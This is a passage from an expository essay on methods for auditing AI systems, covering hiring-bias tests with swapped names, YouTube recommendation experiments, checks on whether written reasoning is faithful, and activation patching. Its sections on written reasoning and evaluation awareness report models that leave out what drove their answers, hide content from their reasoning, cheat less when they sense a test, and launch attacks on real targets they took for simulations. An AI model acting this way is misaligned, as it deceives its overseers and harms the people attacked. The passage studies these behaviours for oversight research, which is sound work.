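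A model can respond to names even if its average gap is zero. Each of the later models treated the two applicants differently in at least 547 pairs, so in the four models without a clear gap, flips in one direction roughly cancelled flips in the other. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Given its gap of 3.01 points, about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-named applicant and 1,460 the White-named one. Many applicants would therefore lose an interview because of their name even though the average gap is near zero or favours their group.

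Some of the flips may be noise. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and treated each answer as deterministic, but a hosted model's answers can vary even at that setting. Submitting identical applications twice would show how often the answer changes by chance. Noise should favour each side about equally, so it can't explain a split of 953 to 443, but it could explain part of the 547.

These tests need many pairs because most pairs get equal answers and contribute nothing to the gap. With 1,000 pairs and the same share of flips, the margin of error for GPT-3.5-turbo would have been 1.5 points, so the audit would probably miss a gap of 0.6 points. The results apply only to the test conditions. The models saw a short structured profile and gave a one-word answer. The researchers also switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, but an employer might leave it on.

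Changing a name can change more than the race it suggests. Names can also suggest education, income or citizenship, and a particular name may have associations of its own. Using many names per group, as Gao and colleagues did, averages out the associations of individual names but not those that the names in a group share.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The jobs, education and skills stayed the same. The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations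 of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

That comparison can't say whether the models responded to gender or to the word "decisive". The way to separate the two is to cross them. Suppose the average estimates came out like this:

| | Female-coded descriptions | Male-coded descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Female name, title and pronouns | $60,000 | $60,600 |
| Male name, title and pronouns | $60,400 | $61,000 |

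The original experiment compares $60,000 with $61,000. The other two cells show that the name, title and pronouns account for $400 of the $1,000 difference, and the descriptions account for the other $600.

Keita and colleagues did this with 300 résumés and four models. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior expert's role. Where this second effect was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who stopped at the first experiment would have overstated the effect of the applicant's stated gender, perhaps by a factor of two or three.

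An edit can also fail to make the change the investigator intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the Native American versions only 48% of the time, and the White versions 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. If a model treats the Native American version like the others, it may not have detected the cue.

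### YouTube's recommendations and users' choices

Recommendation systems are harder to test than hiring models, because each video a person watches affects what the system offers next. Viewing records omit the recommendations people ignored. Bots that follow every recommendation show what YouTube offers, but not whether a real person would have watched something more extreme anyway.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined logs with interventions. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the first 60 videos of the history in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60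 videos. The second always chose the top video in the sidebar, the third chose at random from the sidebar, and the fourth at random from the homepage. Because bots with identical histories still got different recommendations, the researchers repeated the experiment for most people, producing 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person, whichever of the three rules they used. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news, and it grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos before it, but they lasted longer on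 the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between the bots to the user's own preference. This seems a little too strong, because the people whose histories the bots copied were using YouTube with its recommendations on, and may have reached some of the far-right videos by accepting recommendations. The experiment compares what people watched with what they would have watched by following a simple rule from the 61st video on, so it remains unknown what they would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations.

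The experiment is still much better evidence than viewing records against the theory that YouTube's algorithm was pushing people towards extremes in 2021 and 2022. But we can learn little from it about how the algorithm works. YouTube might have identified partisan channels and recommended them less, or favoured popular videos that happened to be moderate, and either could make the bots' viewing less partisan.

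### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An investigator can test whether that text describes the mechanism accurately by adding a hint to the prompt. The investigator asks the same multiple-choice questions with and without a remark such as "a professor told me the answer is C". If the remark changes the answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention the remark.

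Suppose a model answers C on 10 of 100 questions without the hint and on 40 with it. The hint then produced at least 30 of the 40 answers. If the written reasoning admits relying on the hint in 12 cases, at least 18 answers changed because of something that the reasoning left out. (With random sampling, the investigator would need to repeat each question to be sure that the 30 weren't chance.)

*Lie to Me* (2026) uses three language models to judge whether the reasoning text presents the hint as a reason for the answer or just mentions it. Bringing up the hint only to dismiss it doesn't count as an admission. That rule is right when the hint changed the answer. But if the model would have given the same answer without the hint, a dismissal may be accurate, so the judges' verdicts mean little without a comparison run that had no hint. The judges also received at most 4,000 characters of reasoning,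 so they could miss an admission in a longer text.

Investigators can also intervene on a model's written reasoning. A language model takes its own earlier text as input when it generates the next word, so anyone with the necessary access can replace part of the reasoning and let the model continue. This is similar to activation patching, but the replaced part is text that people can read.

In the example above, the investigator could keep the hint in the question and paste in the reasoning from a run without the hint. Suppose the model now answers C on 30 of the 100 questions. Replacing the text has removed 10 of the 30 extra answers, so the hint must produce the other 20 by some route other than the written reasoning. If the number had fallen to 10, the whole effect would have depended on the text.

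Pasted text can be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may react to the mismatch. The investigator can avoid this by resampling, which means cutting the reasoning off before a particular sentence and having the model write many new continuations. The investigator then compares the answers from continuations that include a similar sentence with the answers from those that don't. This comparison is partly observational, because whatever led the model to write the sentence may also have led it to the answer. Inserting the sentence into randomly chosen runs can reduce this problem.

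Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind when it edited the PyPI transcript. The edits changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its target far more than they changed its actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in simulated versions of the same test. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other developers.

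Removing the written reasoning altogether shows what a model can do without it. AISI did this with mathematics problems for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without any written working, solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the less reason there is to assume that its written reasoning contains the steps that mattered.

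AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still had trouble doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. These results show what models can do when instructed, but AISI gave no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

### Rare behaviour

An auditor who sends a model 3,000 random queries and sees no violations can rule out violation rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A single violation among the 3,000 queries would raise the limit to about 0.16%. For a model that handles 10 million requests a day, even a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 violations daily.

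The same formula gives the number of random queries needed to find a rare behaviour. If one query in a million triggers the behaviour, the auditor needs about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger is a secret password of eight letters, there are 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possibilities, and the auditor would need more than 600 billion random guesses for the same chance.

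The queries also have to be independent. Suppose an auditor writes 100 scenarios and rewords each of them 30 times. If the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the 3,000 queries count as only 100 independent ones, and the upper limit on the share of bad scenarios is about 3%.

Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, if the auditor knows which kinds of request are likely to trigger the behaviour. Suppose the one-in-a-million behaviour occurs in 1% of requests about a particular drug, and those requests make up one in 10,000 of all traffic. About 300 queries about that drug then give the same 95% chance of finding the behaviour as 3 million random ones. But not finding it there isn't evidence that it is absent from other subjects, and to calculate a rate for all traffic the auditor still has to know how common each kind of request is.

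### When the input looks like a test

All these limits assume that the model responds to test queries as it would to real ones. Tschantz and colleagues worried that Google might respond differently to visitors it suspected of being automated. They noted that an effect found this way would still be real, but might not occur for ordinary users. Artificial inputs can also hide effects. Keita and colleagues cite hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

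Current models often recognise tests. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or whether considering the question changed what it did.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, presses this distinction. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internals during its own audits and judged that, in 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. As cheema complains, the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

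*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the blogger peralice, reports an experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. Besides identifying the task as a test, the added line may also have suggested that the testers cared about conduct as well as results. A control line that called the task a benchmark of speed would help to separate these explanations.

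Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned the worry into a theorem. It has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- Models can respond to signals that are correlated with testing.
- There are two possible models that behave identically in every tested interaction, given the signals present during tests, but differently in some other interactions.

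No test confined to those interactions can therefore determine which of the two models the tester has, because every possible test record is equally likely under either model. The same is true of Behera and Payal's safe and harmful worlds.

The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, and any finite test has this problem even if the model can't recognise tests. Evaluation awareness gives a reason to expect behaviour to differ specifically between the tested cases and the real ones. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently depending on signs of evaluation, which shows that ordinary training can produce such models.

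A second result limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use. Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand, and let I be the information, in nats, that the model's observations give about which one it is in. The rate of any behaviour can then differ by at most √(2I). If I is 0.02, the difference is at most 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points would require I to be no more than 0.0000005. If the model can always tell tests from real use, the formula gives a value above 1, which sets no limit.

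Making tests more realistic helps, but it gives much better guarantees about common behaviour than about rare behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell apart from real deployment data. This is encouraging, but a model's behaviour may respond to features of the transcript that don't affect its answer to the question "is this a test?"

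Under Santos-Grueiro's conclusion, tests can still find failures and put an upper limit on how often they occur within the range of conditions the tester has covered. An auditor can extend that range by replaying requests from a deployment log, because a replayed request contains no more signs of a test than the original did. This is easiest for a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent that sends emails or moves money needs a simulated world to act in, and flaws in the simulation can reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

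Bad behaviour in a test is also harder to dismiss than good behaviour. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but warned that this wasn't enough to conclude that they never would, because the models might have recognised the tests and the scenarios were few. Experts whom AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether staged temptations provide meaningful evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that the situation is simulated. The PyPI incident supports this recommendation, because the targets that Mythos 5 took to be simulated were real.

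## Experiments that change the model's internal activations

An investigator who pastes different text into a model's written reasoning can measure how much of a hint's effect passes through that text. With white-box access, the investigator can do the same with any activation in the network. Such experiments can answer questions that inputs and outputs usually leave open:

- Which intermediate variable carries an effect from the input to the output?
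- Does the model use a piece of information that its activations contain?
- Which of two algorithms produces the model's answers, if both would give the same ones?

### Activation patching in a transformer

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position in its input. Each layer adds to the values in these lists. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and its MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each position separately. The model computes the logits for the next token from the final list at the last position.

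Patching takes three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate them with two landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the investigator saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", and the investigator records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the investigator overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything that depends on it as usual.

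The investigator also has to choose which site to patch, such as the output of one attention head, or the whole residual stream after the tenth layer at the last token of the landmark's name. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with large sites and moving to smaller ones. They also describe path patching, which lets a changed activation affect only one chosen later component, and so shows whether two components are directly connected.

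To measure the effect, researchers often use the difference between two logits. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The normalised score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75.

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. In this example, the model favours Paris over Rome by 20 to 1 in the clean run and Rome over Paris by 2.7 to 1 in the corrupted run. With the patch, it favours Paris again, by 7.4 to 1.

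Information passes through many sites in turn, and patching any one of them can restore most of the behaviour, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the site produces 75% of it. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, a model that classifies sounds was processing a recording of rain when the researchers replaced the output of its first MLP with the output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer. Patching the second or third MLP instead also changed the answer.

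The pair of prompts determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of one sentence finds those that handle the language. Patching misses components that do the same thing in both runs, even if the answer depends on them.

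The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, swapping the landmark for another and adding random noise to its tokens. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the effect of the early-middle MLPs peaked two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. They recommend swapping because noise may disrupt the model in ways that no ordinary prompt would. They also prefer logit differences to probabilities because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer. If the probability of "Paris" is already close to zero in the corrupted run, a harmful patch can hardly lower it.

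### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that one result doesn't imply the other. They imagine a component C that switches on according to two earlier components, A and B:

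| How C works | Single clean patches that restore the behaviour | Single corrupted patches that break it |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B, C |
| C = A OR B | A, B, C | C |

If a behaviour needs both component A and component B (an AND), corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough (an OR), restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works. An investigator who only restores components, or only corrupts them, can therefore miss both A and B.

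They also describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt is two random words. Restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Prize", because the second word is still wrong. Restoring the neuron's output alone does, because the saved value already reflects what the head did in the clean run.

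A circuit is a part of the network's computation that reproduces a behaviour on its own. To confirm one, an investigator can corrupt everything outside it and check that the behaviour persists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effects also appear on new examples. This evidence applies only to the kinds of prompt tested, and a component can look unimportant if others compensate when it fails.

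### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If the output changes, the component mattered, but an activation can carry many pieces of information. In the Colosseum prompt, it might carry the landmark, the language and that the sentence is about a location. Ablation removes all of these, while a patch from the Louvre prompt replaces the landmark and keeps the language and type of sentence the same.

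Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation, for example one that makes refusals more likely. It can show that an activation can be used to control the model without showing that the model ordinarily uses it. Suppose the copy network from the lending example had a third unit that was 0 for every applicant, and the network approved an applicant whenever any of its three units was 1. Setting the third unit to 1 would make the network approve everyone, even though that unit never causes an approval in ordinary use.

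An interchange intervention, which replaces a unit's value with its value from a run on another input, would correctly show that this unit has no effect. Geiger and colleagues argue that because a network may contain inactive units like this one that can still be used to steer it, successful steering can show how to control the network without showing how it reasons.

### Effects through an intermediate variable

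In an example of Pearl's, a drug affects a disease directly but also gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The drug's effect through aspirin is its indirect effect, and aspirin is the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

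In one experiment, the prompt was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through a particular neuron, an investigator keeps "nurse" in the prompt but sets the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". To measure the direct effect, which does not pass through that neuron, the investigator puts "man" in the prompt and holds the neuron at its "nurse" value.

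Vig and colleagues changed the internal activations of several versions of GPT-2 and some other models. They found that relatively few components accounted for much of the gender bias. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the networks are not linear.

Separating direct and indirect effects is much harder with patients. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) lists four assumptions it requires. The first three are that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the mediator, both the treatment and the outcome, or both the mediator and the outcome. The fourth is that nothing the treatment changes influences both the mediator and the outcome. Randomly assigning the treatment ensures only the first two. It doesn't randomise the mediator, so patients who take aspirin may differ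 from those who don't in ways that affect their recovery. No analysis of the data can confirm that unmeasured factors are absent.

*Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* shows how the fourth assumption can fail. For people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, it separates the benefit that bystanders' chest compressions bring by restoring circulation from any other benefit. The heart's initial rhythm is an obvious factor to adjust for, but it was recorded after the compressions began, so they may have changed it.

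White-box access removes the need for these assumptions. A trial with two treatments and two levels of the mediator has four possible outcomes for each patient, and *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* notes that researchers observe only one of them. The owner of a network can observe all four by running it with each combination of treatment and mediator level. The four outcomes below are for the split network from the lending example, with a good payer whose postcode changes from 1 to 0. The mediator is h₁, which equals R AND Z.

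| Postcode in the input | h₁ as for postcode 1 | h₁ as for postcode 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | refuse |
| 0 | approve | approve |

The total effect of the change is zero, because the network approves in both ordinary runs (top left and bottom right). The direct effect is also zero, because changing the postcode while holding h₁ fixed still gives an approval (bottom left). But the indirect effect is a change from approval to refusal (top right). The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total because the network's other unit normally compensates for the change in h₁. Schuler and colleagues mention that researchers used to require a total effect before looking for mediation, but now recognise that mediation can exist without one.

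Investigators can also measure activations exactly, whereas questionnaires and medical tests measure with some error. In an example from Schuler and colleagues, a mediator scale with a reliability of 0.8, which researchers often consider acceptable, would make the indirect effect look 20% smaller than it is.

An investigator still has to decide which variables to test. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) notes that every component of a model can count as a mediator between input and output. The variable that matters may be a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons and may not correspond to any single one.

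In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that instructions to avoid bias failed in realistic hiring prompts. They then used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the activations that correlated with race and gender, and neutralised the activations along those directions while the models assessed job applicants. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and typically below 1 point, with little loss of general performance.

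This is good evidence that much of the bias passed through those directions. If they had only been correlated with race and gender, and the decisions had depended on something else, neutralising them should have left most of the gap. The experiment doesn't show how later layers turned this information into an interview decision. An outsider could use paired names to confirm that the gap had shrunk, but couldn't have made the edit.

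### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching one site at a time shows where an effect passes, but a set of patches can test a description of the whole computation. Geiger and colleagues write the proposed algorithm as a small structural causal model and match each of its variables to a set of activations in the network. They call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network if

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

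for every matched intervention i. Here τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the activations into one on those variables. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

One example is a task with four shapes. The correct answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm computes Y₁ (whether the first pair matches) and Y₂ (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether Y₁ = Y₂. For the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false". For a second input, (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), Y₁ is false. Using this value of Y₁ in the first computation makes both variables false, so the algorithm's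 answer becomes "true". If the network uses this algorithm, replacing the activations matched to Y₁ with those from the second input should also change its answer to "true".

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which allow 6,561 swaps of Y₁, 6,561 of Y₂, and 531,441 of both together. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and confirmed by computer that the two outputs matched after every swap. For a network that learned the task from examples, inspecting the weights did not reveal whether it used the algorithm, but distributed alignment search found a rotation of the activations after which the algorithm matched.

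Interchange accuracy also separates the two lending networks, which no set of queries can do. Suppose the proposed algorithm computes A = R AND Z and B = R AND NOT Z, approves if either is true, and has A matched to h₁ and B to h₂. The test runs each network on one applicant, with h₁ set to its value for the same or another applicant, which gives 16 combinations. The split network's output matches the algorithm's in all 16, and the copy network's in 11, or 69%. In four of the 16, h₁ comes from the same applicant, so the swap changes nothing and the test measures only ordinary accuracy. The copy network passes all four and fails five of the other 12.

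A coarser description fits both networks. If an investigator matches repayment history to h₁ and h₂ together and always swaps them as a pair, both networks agree perfectly with the rule "approve if R is 1". High interchange accuracy therefore supports an algorithm only at the stated level of detail, and two networks that share a coarse algorithm can still implement it differently.

### How networks add

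Addition provides real examples of this problem, because many procedures produce the same sums. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its model Claude adds two-digit numbers by parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, so the answer must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

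The researchers found the paths by tracing which internal features contributed to the answer. The answer couldn't have shown which method Claude used, since carrying the 1 and combining an estimate with the last digit both give 95. Mistakes wouldn't help much either, because forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, and so can getting the last digit right but estimating too low. Claude's explanation described the wrong method. Anthropic suggested that Claude had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do the arithmetic in its own way.

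Small networks that learn modular addition have provided a more controlled test. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The networks represent numbers as points on circles, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to compute the sum from those points.

The clock method adds angles. On a 12-hour circle, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. A network can do this by multiplying coordinates, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

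The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies between the centre and 7, as does the midpoint of 8 and 6. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1 itself, directly opposite 7. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through 1, the centre and 7, so the line identifies the sum. If the numbers are opposite each other, like 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre, which is on the line for every sum and so doesn't identify any of them. The network can get around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

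Both methods can give the right answer to every question, but their logits differ. In the pizza method, the midpoint is closer to the centre when the numbers are further apart on the circle, which weakens the signal for the right answer. In the clock method, the signal doesn't depend on that distance. An outsider who could obtain exact logits could check for this difference, as Zhong and colleagues did in one of their tests. They also examined the networks' internals and found that networks with ordinary attention tended towards the clock method, while networks with constant attention tended towards the pizza method.

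The 2025 reanalysis *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, argues that networks which seem to use different methods share a more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem explains how several remainders can identify one number. For example, 6 + 8 is 14, the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. In the networks, each circle narrows down the answer in a similar way, though only approximately.

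The interpretability company Goodfire describes an addition module that also solves such smaller problems in parallel, finding the sum modulo the period of each circle. Research summarised by IAIFI, an American research institute, found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. The researchers checked this account with causal interventions.

The difference between multiplying coordinates and taking midpoints remains after the reanalysis. The networks can share an algorithm for combining circles and still differ in what they do on each circle, just as the copy and split networks differ while sharing the rule "approve if R is 1". An investigator who wants to predict how a network will respond to damage may need the finer description.

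### Information that is present but not used

A probe can find information that the model never uses, such as a postcode stored in a unit that the output ignores. Geiger and colleagues explain that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures all the information a layer contains about a concept, in whatever form. For example, if a layer stores 36 and 59, a powerful probe could learn to add them and report 95, even if the model never computed the sum.

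An investigator can test whether the model uses the information a probe finds by swapping the activations' values along the probe's directions between two runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in latent reasoning models. At each step, these models feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing out an intermediate step. Researchers call these states latent thoughts. Earlier work had found apparent signs of reasoning in the latent thoughts of two such models, Coconut and CODI. On a task of following links through a graph, Coconut's thoughts seemed to hold several possible routes at once and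 then narrow them down. On arithmetic, researchers could decode intermediate results from CODI's thoughts.

Aswal and colleagues trained versions of both models from GPT-2 small, and two controls. The first control followed Coconut's training schedule but replaced the thoughts with fixed, learned tokens, so it had no feedback. The second kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up the stages of the schedule.

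On the graph task, the fixed-token model showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut despite having no feedback, while the mixed-schedule model, which had feedback, showed the reverse pattern. On arithmetic, intermediate results were easier to decode from the fixed-token model than from CODI. The patterns, though real, were therefore not evidence of the mechanism that earlier researchers had inferred from them.

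The researchers then removed the thoughts (or the fixed tokens) when testing the models. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
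| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, Coconut did just as well without the thoughts that had looked like a search. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's accuracy by 28 percentage points but improved the mixed-schedule model's, so thoughts can also reduce accuracy.

Removing a model's thoughts can't show whether the model used them when it had them and switched to another method when they were gone. So Aswal and colleagues also patched activations from a clean run into a run on a problem with a different answer. On the graph task, patching the thoughts restored almost none of the original output, while patching the prompt restored much of it. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together had a stronger effect than patching any other site in CODI and both versions of Coconut. In both kinds of experiment, thoughts mattered much more for arithmetic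 than for the graph task, at least in these small models with six thoughts each.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. For some of their evidence, they found the directions in the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive, and multiplied the activations along them by up to 100. On the graph task, this changed the answers of Coconut and the fixed-token model more often than amplifying random directions did. But amplification is a kind of steering, so this shows that the thoughts can influence the answers, not that they do so at their normal strength. The arithmetic results support the conclusion better, because removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's score by 28 points and CODI's by 16, while removing the fixed tokens lowered the fixed-token model's score by only 5.

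## Why internal experiments still leave several explanations

Swapping activations can rule out an algorithm, as it did when the copy network failed 5 of 16 swaps. But an algorithm that passes every swap may not be the one the network runs, because others may pass them all too. Counting all the algorithms that pass with certainty requires trying every explanation, which is feasible only for very small networks.

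### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for networks that compute logic gates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The researchers used the two usual methods of finding an explanation. In the first, they found a circuit in the network and then read each of its neurons as a logic gate. In the second, they started from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that passed every swap when matched to the algorithm's variables.

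Neither route led to a single explanation. On one, the researchers found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in all. On the other, they tested only two algorithms, and both passed, with 159 perfect matches between variables and neurons. The evidence therefore didn't establish which circuit produces the network's output, what its neurons compute, which algorithm the network runs, or where in the network each variable is. This ambiguity is worse than the one caused by reordering and rescaling weights, because it remains even when the investigator knows every weight.

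Several interpretations can fit the same network partly because someone has to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. In another of the XOR networks, the first two neurons of the first hidden layer both become less active as more inputs are on. If we set a low threshold for the first neuron and a high one for the second, the first computes "not both" and the second computes "neither". If we swap the thresholds, the neurons swap roles. Both interpretations fit all the ordinary runs.

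Other explanations hardly differ from one another. In some of them, the output neuron receives two earlier gates, P and Q, which are never both 0. "NOT P" and "Q AND NOT P" then give the same output for every input to the network, because they differ only when both gates are 0. The lending log has the same problem of missing combinations. The figure of 45,500 probably includes many such near-duplicates, so it overstates the number of substantially different explanations.

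Swaps narrowed the choice in this second network. The circuit route left 114,230 readings, while the algorithm route left only 4 of 56 formulas for XOR, with 12 matches to neurons, though the two searches allowed different gates. Two of the four formulas are the same calculation with the labels 0 and 1 reversed. The swaps did not settle where "A or B" is located, because it fits the first and third neurons of the first hidden layer equally well.

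When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm route. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced that number, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs produced fewer circuits but more readings.

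Nobody can list all the explanations of a large model, but Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers. They argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in language models should show why. That seems fair, given how the number of valid circuits grew.

### Maps that do the algorithm's work

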